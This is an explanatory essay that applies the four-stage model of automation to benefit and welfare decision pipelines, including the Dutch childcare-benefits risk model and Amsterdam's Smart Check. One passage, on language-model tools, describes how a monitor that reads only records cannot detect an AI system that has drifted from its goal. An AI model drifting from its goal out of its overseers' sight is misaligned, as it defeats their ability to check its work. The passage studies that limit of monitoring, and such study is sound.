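# Locating automation in decision pipelines with the four-stage information-processing model

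## The four stages and the levels of automation

The four-stage model describes how people and machines divide a task. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens developed it with aircraft and air traffic control in mind. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) proposed four stages of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A machine can do much or little of the work at each stage. Offices that make decisions about people do the same four kinds of work, so an analyst can apply the model to a benefits agency, a hospital or a personnel department.

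In an imaginary benefits office, a woman claims housing benefit through an online form. Software checks that every field is filled in and retrieves her pay records from the tax authority. A statistical model combines the form, the pay records and her earlier claims into a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to contain an error. Her score is high, and the caseworker's screen shows it above a suggestion to suspend payment until she sends more documents. The caseworker reads the file for two minutes and clicks to accept the suggestion. That night the software stops the payment and sends her a letter.

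After the claimant submits her form, software collects the evidence, scores it and suggests an outcome. A caseworker approves the suggestion with a click, the only human action in the process, and software sends the decision. The office can call this a human decision because a caseworker approved it, and the claimant can call it a computer's decision because software had scored the evidence and suggested an outcome before anyone opened her file. Both descriptions are accurate, but an outsider can't tell from either one which step to inspect if the result is wrong.

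The caseworker is the reviewer, the person who formally makes or approves the decision after seeing the machine's output. The check on the form is a gate, a point where some cases continue and others stop. If a claimant leaves a field blank, her application never reaches the scoring model, and the caseworker never learns that she applied.

Whether the scoring counts as automation depends on the definition. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) gives a widely accepted one from the aviation researcher Charles Billings, who defined automation as a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. The risk score hardly fits this definition, since a caseworker intervenes after it. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) uses a broader definition, under which automation is any device or system that wholly or partly does something a person used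 to do, wholly or partly. The four-stage model needs the broader definition because most of the automation it describes is partial.

### The ten levels of 1978

Early human-factors work tended to assign each function to people or machines, whichever did it better. In 1951 Paul Fitts published a list that gave judgment and improvisation to people and fast, precise responses to machines. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people later commonly thought of a system as either automated or not, and Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter that idea.

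*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. Nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone at depth, and an operator on the surface had to cope with murky water and delayed signals. Practical designs therefore gave the computer some of the work for some of the time, and engineers needed terms for the levels between manual control and full automation.

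The scale runs from 1, where the computer offers no help, to 10, where it acts alone. Five of the levels, paraphrased here from the 2000 paper's version, mark the main changes as automation increases.

| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every lawful outcome, from full payment to refusal |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Proposes suspension; the caseworker is free to choose otherwise |
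| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | Suspends payment at five o'clock unless the caseworker objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Suspends payment and notifies the caseworker afterwards |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring people | Suspends payment without involving any caseworker |

The levels between these are smaller steps. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few, and at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion once a person approves. The only difference between levels 8 and 9 is that the computer reports what it did on request at level 8 and at its own discretion at level 9.

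The National Research Council panel described the levels of automation as qualitative and relative, and did not intend them as an ordinal measure. Moving from level 4 to level 6 therefore does not make an office 50% more automated, and an average of several levels has no meaning. Other researchers divided the range differently. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, for example, used five levels in a 1995 experiment that Gawron summarises.

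### From one scale to four stages

The scale covers options, suggestions, approval, vetoes and notice, but not how information reached the person who chooses. Two caseworkers may choose from the same outcomes even though one has read the whole file and the other has seen only a number between 0 and 100.

The 1998 panel concluded that the scale best fitted the selection of decisions and actions. It treated the intake of information as a separate process, and compared this separation to the one between sensors and effectors. Sensors, such as eyes, radars and information networks, take in information, while effectors, such as hands and industrial robots, do physical work according to a plan. The panel gave information its own scale and treated the execution of an action as a third dimension.

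The benefits office example shows why execution needs separate treatment. When the caseworker clicks to accept the suggestion and the software then stops the payment, the office is at level 5 on the 1978 scale. The panel allowed for another description. It noted that at levels 2 to 4 an operator might carry out advice by hand or pass it on with a single computer input. On that description, the office is at level 4 for the decision, with automated execution. This is more useful to an investigator because it distinguishes who made the decision from what carried it out.

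The panel's information scale still combined gathering data with drawing conclusions from them. Parasuraman and colleagues split that scale in two, which gave them four stages. The stages follow a simple account of how a person handles a task, in which the person takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses what to do, and acts.

**Acquisition** means gathering, selecting and ordering the cases and data that later steps will use. In air traffic control, software can pick out the aircraft in a sector or about to enter it. It may grey out the others (highlighting) or remove them from the display (filtering), and this choice affects whether anyone can notice a mistake. In the benefits office, acquisition includes retrieving pay records, checking for completeness and ordering the caseworker's list.

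**Analysis** combines data into an inference or prediction. A computer does this when it uses the position, heading and speed of two aircraft to estimate when they will meet, as does a model that turns a claimant's records into a risk score. The 1998 panel counted an explicit estimate of confidence as a mark of higher information automation, so a risk score with a stated margin of error would rank above one without it.

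**Decision selection** means choosing one course of action among several. It differs in kind from the earlier stages because it requires weighing how bad each possible error would be, even if nobody writes the weights down. An estimate that two aircraft will meet in four minutes does not settle whether one should climb, turn or wait. A conflict-resolution aid performs this stage for a controller when it proposes a particular manoeuvre. In the benefits office, the line of text that suggests suspension serves the same function, and somebody must have judged how bad it is to stop a payment that a family is owed.

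**Action implementation** means carrying out the choice. A controller can speak an instruction to a pilot or transmit the computer's version with one keystroke. The panel recognised only two settings for this stage, manual and automatic, whereas the 2000 paper treats every stage as a continuum. Office work can fall between the two. For example, software may draft the letter that stops a payment and leave a clerk to correct, sign and post it.

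### A level for each stage

A system therefore has a level of automation at each of the four stages rather than a single overall level, and these four levels make up its stage profile. Two offices can have the same level of decision automation and otherwise work very differently.

Suppose that decision selection is at level 2 in both offices, so the screen lists every lawful outcome and recommends none. In the first office, caseworkers read all claims in order of arrival, ask claimants for pay slips, add up the income themselves and write the letters. Automation is low for acquisition, analysis and action implementation. In the second office, software fetches the pay records, sorts the claims by risk score and shows the score beside the menu. Once the caseworker has picked an outcome, the software changes the payment and sends the notice. Automation is high for the same three stages.

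Suppose the tax authority's database confuses two people who share a name. In the first office, the caseworker has the claimant's own pay slips, so the mistake may never enter the file. In the second, the wrong salary raises the risk score and moves the claim up the list before a caseworker sees it, and nothing in the menu of outcomes shows the error. Describing both offices only as "level 2, human decides" would miss this difference.

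### Ceilings for air traffic control

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their 2000 paper to guide the design of automation as well as describe it. They proposed judging a type and level of automation mainly by its effects on human performance, and then by other criteria such as its reliability and the harm that the resulting decisions and actions could cause. They used these criteria to set upper limits on automation in air traffic control. Acquisition and analysis could be highly automated if the automation was reliable. In risky situations, decision selection should go no higher than level 4, at which the computer suggests a decision.

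The National Research Council panel had reached much the same position in 1998. It accepted high levels of decision automation for tasks with little uncertainty or risk, such as handing an aircraft over to the next controller, because the consequences are easy to predict. Instructing a pilot is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction wrongly. For such tasks, the panel held that automation should do no more than suggest a preferred alternative, unless designers could prevent lapses of vigilance, loss of situation awareness, fading skills and poorer teamwork. When the system suggested a single action, the panel also wanted people to carry it out by hand, because doing so would prompt them to review the advice and perhaps catch an error.

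Some experimental evidence supports the caution. Gawron reports that in Endsley and Kiris's comparison, the share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. This single laboratory result does not show that the limit belongs at level 4, so the panel's boundary is better read as expert judgment about a safety-critical job.

An upper bound permits automation up to a certain level but doesn't require it. The panel rejected the mere availability of computers as a reason to automate. Applied to the benefits office, its rule would let software acknowledge a claim without asking anyone, because a mistaken acknowledgement does little harm. Stopping a household's rent money has uncertain and possibly severe consequences, so the software should at most make a suggestion there.

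### Automation bias

Limiting automation to suggestions protects people only if the reviewer can tell a bad suggestion from a good one and is willing to reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and overlook evidence against it, leads to two kinds of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission by accepting a suggested suspension even though the pay slips in the file contradict it. An error of omission occurs when a caseworker passes a claim with an obvious mistake because the software did not flag it.

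The National Research Council panel listed detecting unexpected, infrequent events among the known weaknesses of skilled controllers. A reviewer of mostly sound suggestions is looking for such events, so laziness is a poor explanation for most missed errors. More reliable automation leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to catch, but it can also make the reviewer less likely to notice them, since people who seldom find a fault have less reason to keep checking. This complicates the advice to automate information heavily when the automation is reliable.

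### How far the model can be trusted

Parasuraman and colleagues called their four stages a gross simplification of human information processing and acknowledged that the stages overlap in real tasks. For example, a caseworker who sees a surprising risk score may request another document, which returns the claim from analysis to acquisition. The 1998 panel had likewise recognised that taking in information and selecting actions influence each other through feedback loops, and it separated them for convenience.

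The model also has a numbered scale only for decision selection. An analyst can write "level 4" for a suggested suspension, but has no equivalent number for retrieving pay records. A profile has to rate the other stages with words such as low, moderate or high, which mean little without a description of what the software does. The panel's list of six information functions helps somewhat. These are filtering items, sending different information to different users, transforming data, stating the system's confidence, checking its sources against each other and answering flexible requests. By the panel's definition, information automation is high in a system with all six functions and low in a system with none.

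In a later reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning went further, agreeing with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the outcomes probably depend on more than information processing. If they are right, a stage profile is a weak basis for predicting how well a caseworker will perform. The objection matters much less when the profile is used to record which steps software carries out, because an investigator can establish that from the software and the office's procedures. A related complaint is that the 1978 scale gave designers no guidance, but *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that Sheridan and Verplank never meant it to.

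## Drawing the pipeline and assigning each step to a stage

To build the stage profile of a real office, an investigator first needs a list of steps. The office's own account may name the scoring model and the caseworker but omit the online form, the nightly data transfer and the sorting of the work queue. To make a fuller list, the investigator identifies whose outcome is at stake, lists every step from the first data pull to the notice, records each step's input, output and operator, and marks every gate. The investigator then assigns stages and levels, and finally compiles the profile.

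### Listing the steps

In the benefits office, the person is the claimant and the outcome is whether her rent money arrives. Choosing this person and outcome determines where the map begins. A map that started from the caseworker's screen would begin at the risk score and omit every applicant who never got past the form. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar order for power grids, railways and air traffic. It first sets out the outside people, systems and rules that affect the software, then shows how each function turns inputs into outputs and passes them on.

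Manuals alone are a poor basis for a list of the pipeline's steps. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed one of its automatic control systems could not fail. The user manual did not describe the system, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override. In an office, an investigator can follow one claim forward from the form and trace one letter back to the data behind it. A step that appears on only one of these routes needs an explanation.

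The operator of a step is the person or software that does the work, and the entry should also name the organisation that is responsible for it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument. An entry that lists only "chatbot" or "model" therefore leaves out the organisation that has to correct a mistake.

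At each gate, the investigator writes down which cases stop, what happens to them and who can see a list of them. If nobody can see a list, the investigator should record that too.

### Tests for assigning a stage

A step that hides cases or data from later steps belongs to acquisition, and the map should show it as filtering. Fetching and sorting records also belong to acquisition, but they leave everything visible.

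A step belongs to analysis if it infers a fact, such as "this claim probably contains an error", and to decision selection if it names an action, such as "suspend payment". Some screens do both. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool used in an electricity grid control room, which shows operators the evidence for and against a range of options. The evidence is analysis and the range of options is decision selection, at level 2 or 3 depending on whether the tool has narrowed the range. A tool that showed the same evidence under a single recommended option would be at level 4.

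A step involves action implementation if it changes the person's legal or practical position. Stopping a payment changes whether a household can pay its rent, even if the office calls it a temporary hold. A letter can change the claimant's legal position too, for example by starting the time limit for an appeal.

A step that meets several of these tests probably contains several steps, and the investigator should split it wherever it has separate outputs.

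Decision selection keeps the numbers of the 1978 scale. For the other stages, the example below uses a simple working scale of four words, which is not part of the 2000 model:

- **Manual:** a person does the work.
- **Assisted:** a person does the work with help from software.
- **Checked:** software does the work, and a person checks each case before it goes on.
- **Automatic:** software does the work, and nobody checks individual cases.

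Other researchers apply the ten levels more widely. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) give the example of a system that is at level 10 when it carries out an action the user has chosen, but at level 4 when it only suggests an insight from the data. Their example shows why one tool may need several ratings. In a map of decisions about people, however, a 4 for a suggested insight would look equivalent to a 4 for a suggested suspension, so it is safer to use the numbers only for decision selection.

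### A benefit claim in ten steps

The table maps the imaginary housing benefit office and adds a few details. Claimants may post paper pay slips, and software continues payment without review when the risk score is below a threshold.

| Step | Input → output | Operator | Gate | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Form check | Answers → complete form or error message | Software | Incomplete forms stop | Acquisition | Automatic |
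| 2. Pay records | Name and birth date → tax authority's records | Software | None | Acquisition | Automatic |
| 3. Posted documents | Paper pay slips → entries in the file | Clerk | None | Acquisition | Manual |
| 4. Risk score | Form, records and earlier claims → score | Statistical model | None | Analysis | Automatic |
| 5. Threshold | Score → continued payment or referral | Software | Low scores skip review | Decision selection | 8 |
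| 6. Work queue | Referred claims → list, highest score first | Software | None | Acquisition | Automatic |
| 7. Suggestion | Score and file → "suspend payment" | Software | None | Decision selection | 4 |
| 8. Review | Suggestion and file → chosen outcome | Caseworker | Cleared claims go to payment | Decision selection | 4, with step 7 |
| 9. Payment change | Chosen outcome → stopped payment | Software | None | Action implementation | Automatic |
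| 10. Notice | Chosen outcome → letter to claimant | Software | None | Action implementation | Automatic |

Steps 7 and 8 are both at level 4 because that level describes the relation between a suggestion and the person who is free to reject it. Step 5 is at level 8 because caseworkers can look up the payments that continued without review but are not notified of them. If the software sent caseworkers a list of these payments every evening, the step would be at level 7.

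Stages can repeat and occur out of order. Sorting the queue is acquisition, but it happens after the risk score and depends on it. An investigator who expects each stage to occur only once might classify the sorting as analysis and overlook its effect on which claims a caseworker sees first.

Claims also take different routes through the office, and each route needs its own profile. For a referred claim, acquisition is automatic except for the posted documents, analysis is automatic, decision selection is at level 4 and action implementation is automatic. For a claim with a low score, decision selection is at level 8. A claim with an incomplete form is never scored and never reaches a caseworker. If the office reported only that "caseworkers decide, at level 4", it would be describing only the referred claims.

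### Gates inside acquisition

The form check is acquisition because it controls which applications later steps receive. For an applicant who cannot get past it, the check is also a complete decision. The software reads the fields (acquisition), infers that the form is incomplete (analysis), blocks the form instead of accepting it with a query (decision selection) and displays an error message (action implementation). Whoever wrote the rule weighed the harm of turning away an eligible family against the work of handling an incomplete form.

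The map should record both readings. Step 1 keeps its row in the main table, rated "acquisition, automatic". Beneath it, the investigator adds a second profile for the gate alone, with acquisition, analysis and action implementation rated automatic. Decision selection is rated level 10 because the software blocks the form without telling any caseworker. The second profile shows how the gate affects a person who is stopped there, which the main row leaves out because it covers only the gate's effect on the pipeline. Hiring software needs the same two entries when a screening question can end an application.

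An analyst could subdivide steps indefinitely, since even checking one field involves reading, inferring, choosing and acting. A practical limit is to subdivide a step only if some cases end or change route there. Retrieving pay records (step 2) needs no inner profile as long as every claim continues afterwards. If the office began rejecting claims when it found no matching record, step 2 would need an inner profile because some cases would end there.

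### Language-model tools that work in a single pass

A language model can cover several rows of the table in one output. In another version of the benefits office, when the caseworker opens a claim, a language-model tool reads the file, summarises it, proposes an outcome and drafts the letter. The summary, proposed outcome and draft letter appear on one page, and the office's diagram shows a single box labelled "AI assistant".

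The investigator can assign each part of the page to a stage by what that part does for the next person in the pipeline, even though the model produced the page in one pass. The order of the paragraphs is a poor guide to how the model reached its proposal, because the summary may not have led to the proposed outcome.

| Part of the page | Stage | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of documents to mention | Acquisition | Which parts of the file the summary omits |
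| "The March pay slip shows 96 hours" | Acquisition | Whether the slip shows 96 hours |
| "Income appears understated" | Analysis | Which facts support the inference |
| "Suspend payment" | Decision selection | Which other outcomes the screen offers |
| The draft letter | Action implementation | Who edits the letter and who sends it |

The levels depend on how the caseworker uses the page. If she reads the whole file and uses the summary to navigate it, acquisition is assisted. If she reads only the summary, acquisition is automatic, and anything the summary omits is filtered out before she sees it. The proposal is at level 4 in both cases. The investigator should also note whether she can reject one part and keep the rest, because with a single "approve" button, one click would approve the summary, the inference, the outcome and the letter.

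Ziadeh and Knoche found a similar arrangement in research on AI systems that explain their outputs. Many automated the entire analysis and let users only accept or reject a recommendation. The studies testing these systems had not examined whether users wanted the software to finish the analysis before involving them. Ziadeh and Knoche advise identifying which parts of a task need automation and then choosing a level for each, which is difficult with a single accept-or-reject button.

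Reported facts should be separated from inferences because the two need different checks. A caseworker can judge whether "income appears understated" follows from the facts on the page. But she cannot tell from the page whether the pay slip shows 96 hours or 69, because either number would look equally plausible. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this point for monitors that check whether an AI system has kept to its goal. If two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor that reads only the record cannot classify both correctly, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. In the benefits office, a second language model could catch the wrong number only if it read the pay slip as well as the summary.

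One of their examples is a Deloitte report, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The error became known only after a university researcher alerted the media. A quotation looks like acquisition on a stage map because it normally means that someone has retrieved a text, but in this case there was no such text. An investigator therefore has to trace quotations and figures to their source before accepting them as acquired data.

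Public descriptions of real deployments often give too little detail to assign each step to a stage. According to Li and colleagues, Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. The tools write software and do not decide about people, but the description has the same form as "the system suggests, the caseworker approves". It identifies who approves the code, but a stage profile would also need to show who selected the files the model read, who worked out what needed changing, whether the engineer saw alternatives, and what released the code after approval.

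### Objections to dividing the work

A pipeline can still be mapped when people move back and forth between stages, because each visit to a step has an input and an output that an investigator can inspect. Ziadeh and Knoche describe users who switch between making sense of data and making decisions, some about the analysis itself, such as which chart to make, and others about the world, such as which medication to give a patient. A caseworker behaves similarly when she notices a gap in the pay slips, requests another document and reads the file again. The ten-step list needs a return arrow from step 8 to step 3 to show this, which makes the map untidier.

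Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and other researchers on human–machine teamwork raise a more serious difficulty. They argue that people and machines depend on each other throughout a task, so a design should not begin by dividing the work between them. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises Johnson's alternative, co-active design, which analyses these dependences to work out what a machine should do. The table of ten steps is open to this criticism. It assigns the risk score to a model and the review to a caseworker, but neither row shows that reviews will affect later scores if the office trains its next model on them. The map by Leyli-abadi and colleagues does better because it includes functions for collecting the operator's feedback and learning from the operator's actions, and the flows of information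 between them. An investigator can do something similar by drawing an arrow from step 8 back to step 4.

Shneiderman objects that a single scale of automation reduces human control to whatever the machine doesn't do. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, both of which can be high, as in a surgical robot that allows a surgeon to make more precise incisions. He thinks the four stages refine the old levels but still imply that full automation is the goal. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the 2000 paper, which capped risky decisions at level 4. His distinction does expose a gap in the table, though, because step 9 would be "automatic" both in an office where the caseworker can restore a payment the same afternoon and in one where she has to wait a month for the software supplier to do it.

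A further column, for who can stop or reverse each step, would fill the gap. Kaber summarizes an objection by the researcher Neelam Naikar that supports this addition: levels of automation describe who does what but leave out who *can* do what. The column should also cover limits on people. Shneiderman warns against excessive human control and gives examples of devices that prevent dangerous mistakes, such as the lock on a self-cleaning oven. The office's equivalent might be software that stops a caseworker from suspending payment for longer than the law allows.

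Kaber opened a wider dispute with an article on the levels of automation in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms his article noted, including that the levels do not identify who is responsible for a system's outcomes. Kaber wanted to repair the approach by describing more fully how people respond to each level. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on practitioners' experience, thought it might be time to abandon it. Several airlines had dropped their rigid definitions of levels because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in combinations that fit no simple ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

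Much of this evidence counts against ranking a whole system on one scale, which a stage profile avoids. Jamieson and Skraaning also considered separate scales for each stage, and objected that researchers who used them would drift towards describing unique situations instead of making general predictions for designers. That is a loss for a cockpit designer, but an investigator who wants to know how a benefits office stopped one woman's rent money needs a description of that particular case.

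Wickens (2017) defended the four-stage model in the same exchange. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, he argued that both simplifying and elaborating the model could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. He worked with the degree of automation, a measure that combines stages and levels. Slides hosted by NASA give an example of a simplified model, reducing the four stages to two questions, "what's going on" and "what do we do?" An investigator can use this version when software fetches and interprets data so closely together that acquisition and analysis cannot be separated, but the map then no longer shows whether an error came from a wrong record or a wrong inference.

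Wickens claimed to answer only some of the concerns, and researchers still disagree about whether stages predict human performance. But Kaber reports that even the critic Mary Cummings, who saw no value in the levels for design, accepted that they could classify systems, which is how a map uses them. Kaber treated the rival methods as complementary. He recommended using the original levels at the start of a system's life and observing users' habits once it was in operation. In a benefits office that already runs its software, the investigator should therefore observe caseworkers before finishing the map, since some may open the pay slips before they look at the score and others may never open them.

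Two investigators may still disagree about which stage a step belongs to. One might assign the threshold in step 5 to analysis because it only sorts claims into low and high risk, while the other might assign it to decision selection because low-risk claims go straight to payment. If both record the same input, output, operator and gate for the step, they will both know to ask who set the threshold and what happens to the claims above and below it.

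## Finding what was filtered out before a person looked

Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out in their 2000 paper that highlighting leaves all the data on the screen, while filtering may remove some of it. A person may still notice data that the software didn't highlight, but not data that it removed.

Filtering can remove whole cases before they reach a reviewer, or remove facts from the cases that do. A reviewer may sense that a file is missing a page, but has no reason to ask about a file that never arrived. The risk threshold in the imaginary benefits office is a filter as well as a decision, because no caseworker sees the claims that score below it. Hiring software that rejects applicants before a recruiter looks has the same effect, and so does a ranked list that staff never read to the end.

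### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits service used a statistical model to choose which applications for rent and childcare benefit its staff would check by hand. The state secretary for finance described the model in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Once a month, before payments went out, the model scored every draft decision from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

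Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, and the cut-off depended on how many staff were free. An application that was checked in a quiet month might therefore have gone straight to payment in a busy one. Another automated step then removed applications whose review would have disrupted other work, such as handling objections and complaints. A map of this pipeline needs to include both the cut-off and the removal step.

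For rent benefit, the inputs included the rent, the floor area, the other residents and the applicant's income. For childcare benefit, they included the type of care, its distance from the home, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. The model also used Dutch nationality as a yes-or-no input until October 2018 for childcare benefit and April 2019 for rent benefit. The Dutch data protection authority judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Another input was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the service had used to estimate how long the person had lived in the country. In a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the state secretary acknowledged that this input was also linked to nationality.

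The inputs to the childcare benefit risk model changed over time. The Ministerie van Financiën's year-by-year list, *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, shows that the model used the number of people registered at an address in all six years from 2014 to 2019, but used changes in the method of payment in only two. An investigator who wants to explain why a family was selected therefore needs the version of the model that scored that family.

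According to the 2022 letter, about 79,000 people had their applications checked after selection between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published with that letter, shows that 23% of the selected group had a partner, compared with 86% of all recipients. The ministry could not rule out bias, though it pointed out that nationality alone could not lead to selection and that low-income households receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the pattern.

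The reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) criticised the service for leaving them without an explanation. Hiding the score prevents reviewers from deferring to it, but hiding the reason is harder to defend. If a wrong address had made a childcare centre look suspiciously far away, the reviewer had no way of knowing to check the distance.

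### Why selection is already a consequence

The ministry stressed that staff, not the model, always decided entitlement. But the service held back payment during the check. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment, which could put them in financial difficulty, a risk acknowledged in the 2021 letter. Existing recipients kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for. When an applicant failed to send a document, or the service failed to record it properly, staff could reduce a benefit that was correct.

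Until the end of 2019, staff also applied the law strictly. They could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because some information was missing or a parent had left a small part of her own contribution unpaid. Two families with the same small mistake could therefore fare very differently, depending on which one the model had selected. The service also passed the scores to staff who assessed signs of abuse, and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections and in work on terrorist financing.

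The benefits service later examined whether staff had treated the selected applicants more harshly than people picked for other checks. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) counted nearly 93,000 selected applications, of which 60–70% ended with a lower benefit or none. Reviewers compared samples of these files with files from other checks and found no sign of harsher handling. In the childcare sample, 221 of the 448 applicants asked for information did not reply fully, and staff sent reminders to 71 of them. In the comparison group, staff sent reminders to only 14 of 197.

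The rent comparison group turned out to be unsuitable, and the study deliberately left open whether the model had selected the right people. Its result is about the reviewers and doesn't show that the model's filtering was sound. Applicants the model passed over would not have gone through this check at all. The 60–70% figure doesn't measure the model's accuracy either, because some of those reductions followed from missing paperwork and no matching figure exists for the applications that staff never opened.

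The model was only one part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Dienst Toeslagen found about 5,500 officially recognised victims among the more than 80,000 people the model had selected, which suggests that most victims came under suspicion in other ways.

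### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam hoped to avoid these failures with Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Investigations can involve bank statements, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit. By the city's own figures, more than half of them found no wrongdoing.

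Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. The model sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Staff received more information than their counterparts in the national service. The tool showed which data had led to the label, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's national Algorithm Register. One employee then checked whether the case deserved an investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

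Unflagged applications went to an ordinary caseworker, who could still refer them to the investigators. Smart Check hid less than the national model did because somebody opened every file, though the label could still influence how closely that person read it.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. In response, the city reweighted the training data, giving Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among past cases that had deserved investigation, and doing the reverse among cases that had not. Most of the gap then disappeared on the test data.

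In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than the old process, and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation. The city ended the pilot that November.

Whether such a filter looks biased depends partly on the measure. The city compared the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. For the original model, this was 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also calculated the share of each group's flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants (39.60%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.33%). The city's reweighting narrowed the first gap, but the second grew substantially. An investigator should therefore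 give the formula behind any claim that a filter is fair.

Accounts differ on whether people screened the pilot's applications independently. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving the city with nothing to compare the model against. The difference matters because independent screening could have caught cases the model missed.

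After the Smart Check pilot ended, the city went back to having caseworkers filter applications by choosing which ones to investigate. The city's own test had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to this process was also a decision. Filtering by people needs the same tests as filtering by a statistical model, but few offices run them.

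### Errors in files that nobody opens

Suppose the imaginary benefits office pays 100,000 recipients and its model flags 1,000 of them. Caseworkers open those 1,000 files and find errors in 300, so the manager reports a hit rate of 30%. If 2% of the other 99,000 files also contain an error, nobody sees those 1,980 errors, and the office has found only 300 of 2,280, or about 13%.

The manager can't calculate the 13% from the opened files, because those files would look the same if the rest of the caseload were much cleaner or much worse.

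| Error rate in the 99,000 unopened files | Errors nobody sees | Share of all errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 198 | 60% |
| 2% | 1,980 | 13% |
| 5% | 4,950 | 6% |

The example also contains the best argument for filtering. If the office has staff to open only 1,000 files, 99,000 will stay closed however it chooses. Choosing at random would find about 23 errors and put 977 blameless households through a check, while choosing with the model finds 300 errors and puts 700 blameless households through one. Opening every file would find the most errors, but it would burden recipients as well as staff. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every welfare applicant at home, and Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, wanted Smart Check to confine checks to people who needed them.

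An advisory council that included benefit recipients disagreed. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The arithmetic above can't settle that dispute because it only compares ways to allocate a fixed number of checks, assuming that the checks are worth making and that people accept being scored.

### Learning from selected cases

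Offices often train the next model on the results of past checks, which can distort it. Suppose half of the 100,000 recipients live in the north of the city and half in the south, and both halves make mistakes equally often. The office opens 900 northern files and 100 southern ones, and finds errors in 30% of each. Its records now hold 270 northern errors and 30 southern ones. A model that treats unopened files as correct will predict nine times as many mistakes in the north, and next month it will send caseworkers even more northern files.

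A model trained only on the opened files avoids that mistake, because its training data has the same 30% in both halves. But its scores will be too high unless somebody corrects them, because errors are about 13 times as common in that data as among recipients in general. Neither model can learn about a type of error that never causes anyone to open a file.

Smart Check's scores were inflated. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low as a result. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

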